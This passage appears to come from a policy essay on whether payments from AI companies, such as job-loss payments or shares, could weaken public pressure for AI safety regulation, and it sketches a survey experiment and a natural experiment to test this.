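Payments for lost jobs could still remove the part of public pressure that matters most to politicians. Suppose 80 people in a hundred mildly favour safety rules, but only five of them, all of whom have lost their jobs, write to Congress. If a monthly payment satisfies those five, they will stop writing, even though the next poll will look the same. These results don't measure how many people would vote or protest because of the danger alone.

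Nobody appears to have tested whether payments from AI companies change what people want governments to do about catastrophic risk. The OpenResearch study found that $1,000 a month had little effect on political preferences, but those payments didn't depend on how well AI companies did. Researchers can use evidence from oil, tobacco and nuclear waste as a guide to what to look for, but not to estimate how large the effect would be for AI.

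A first experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could ask 4,000 people whether the government should delay the most powerful models, after telling a random half of them that they would get $1,000 a year from AI shares and that a delay would reduce it. With that sample, they could probably detect a difference of about four points, the size of the German effect. But people may respond differently to a promise in a survey than to money they actually have. If AI companies do put shares into the government's investment accounts for children, researchers could compare parents whose children just qualify with parents whose children are slightly too old.
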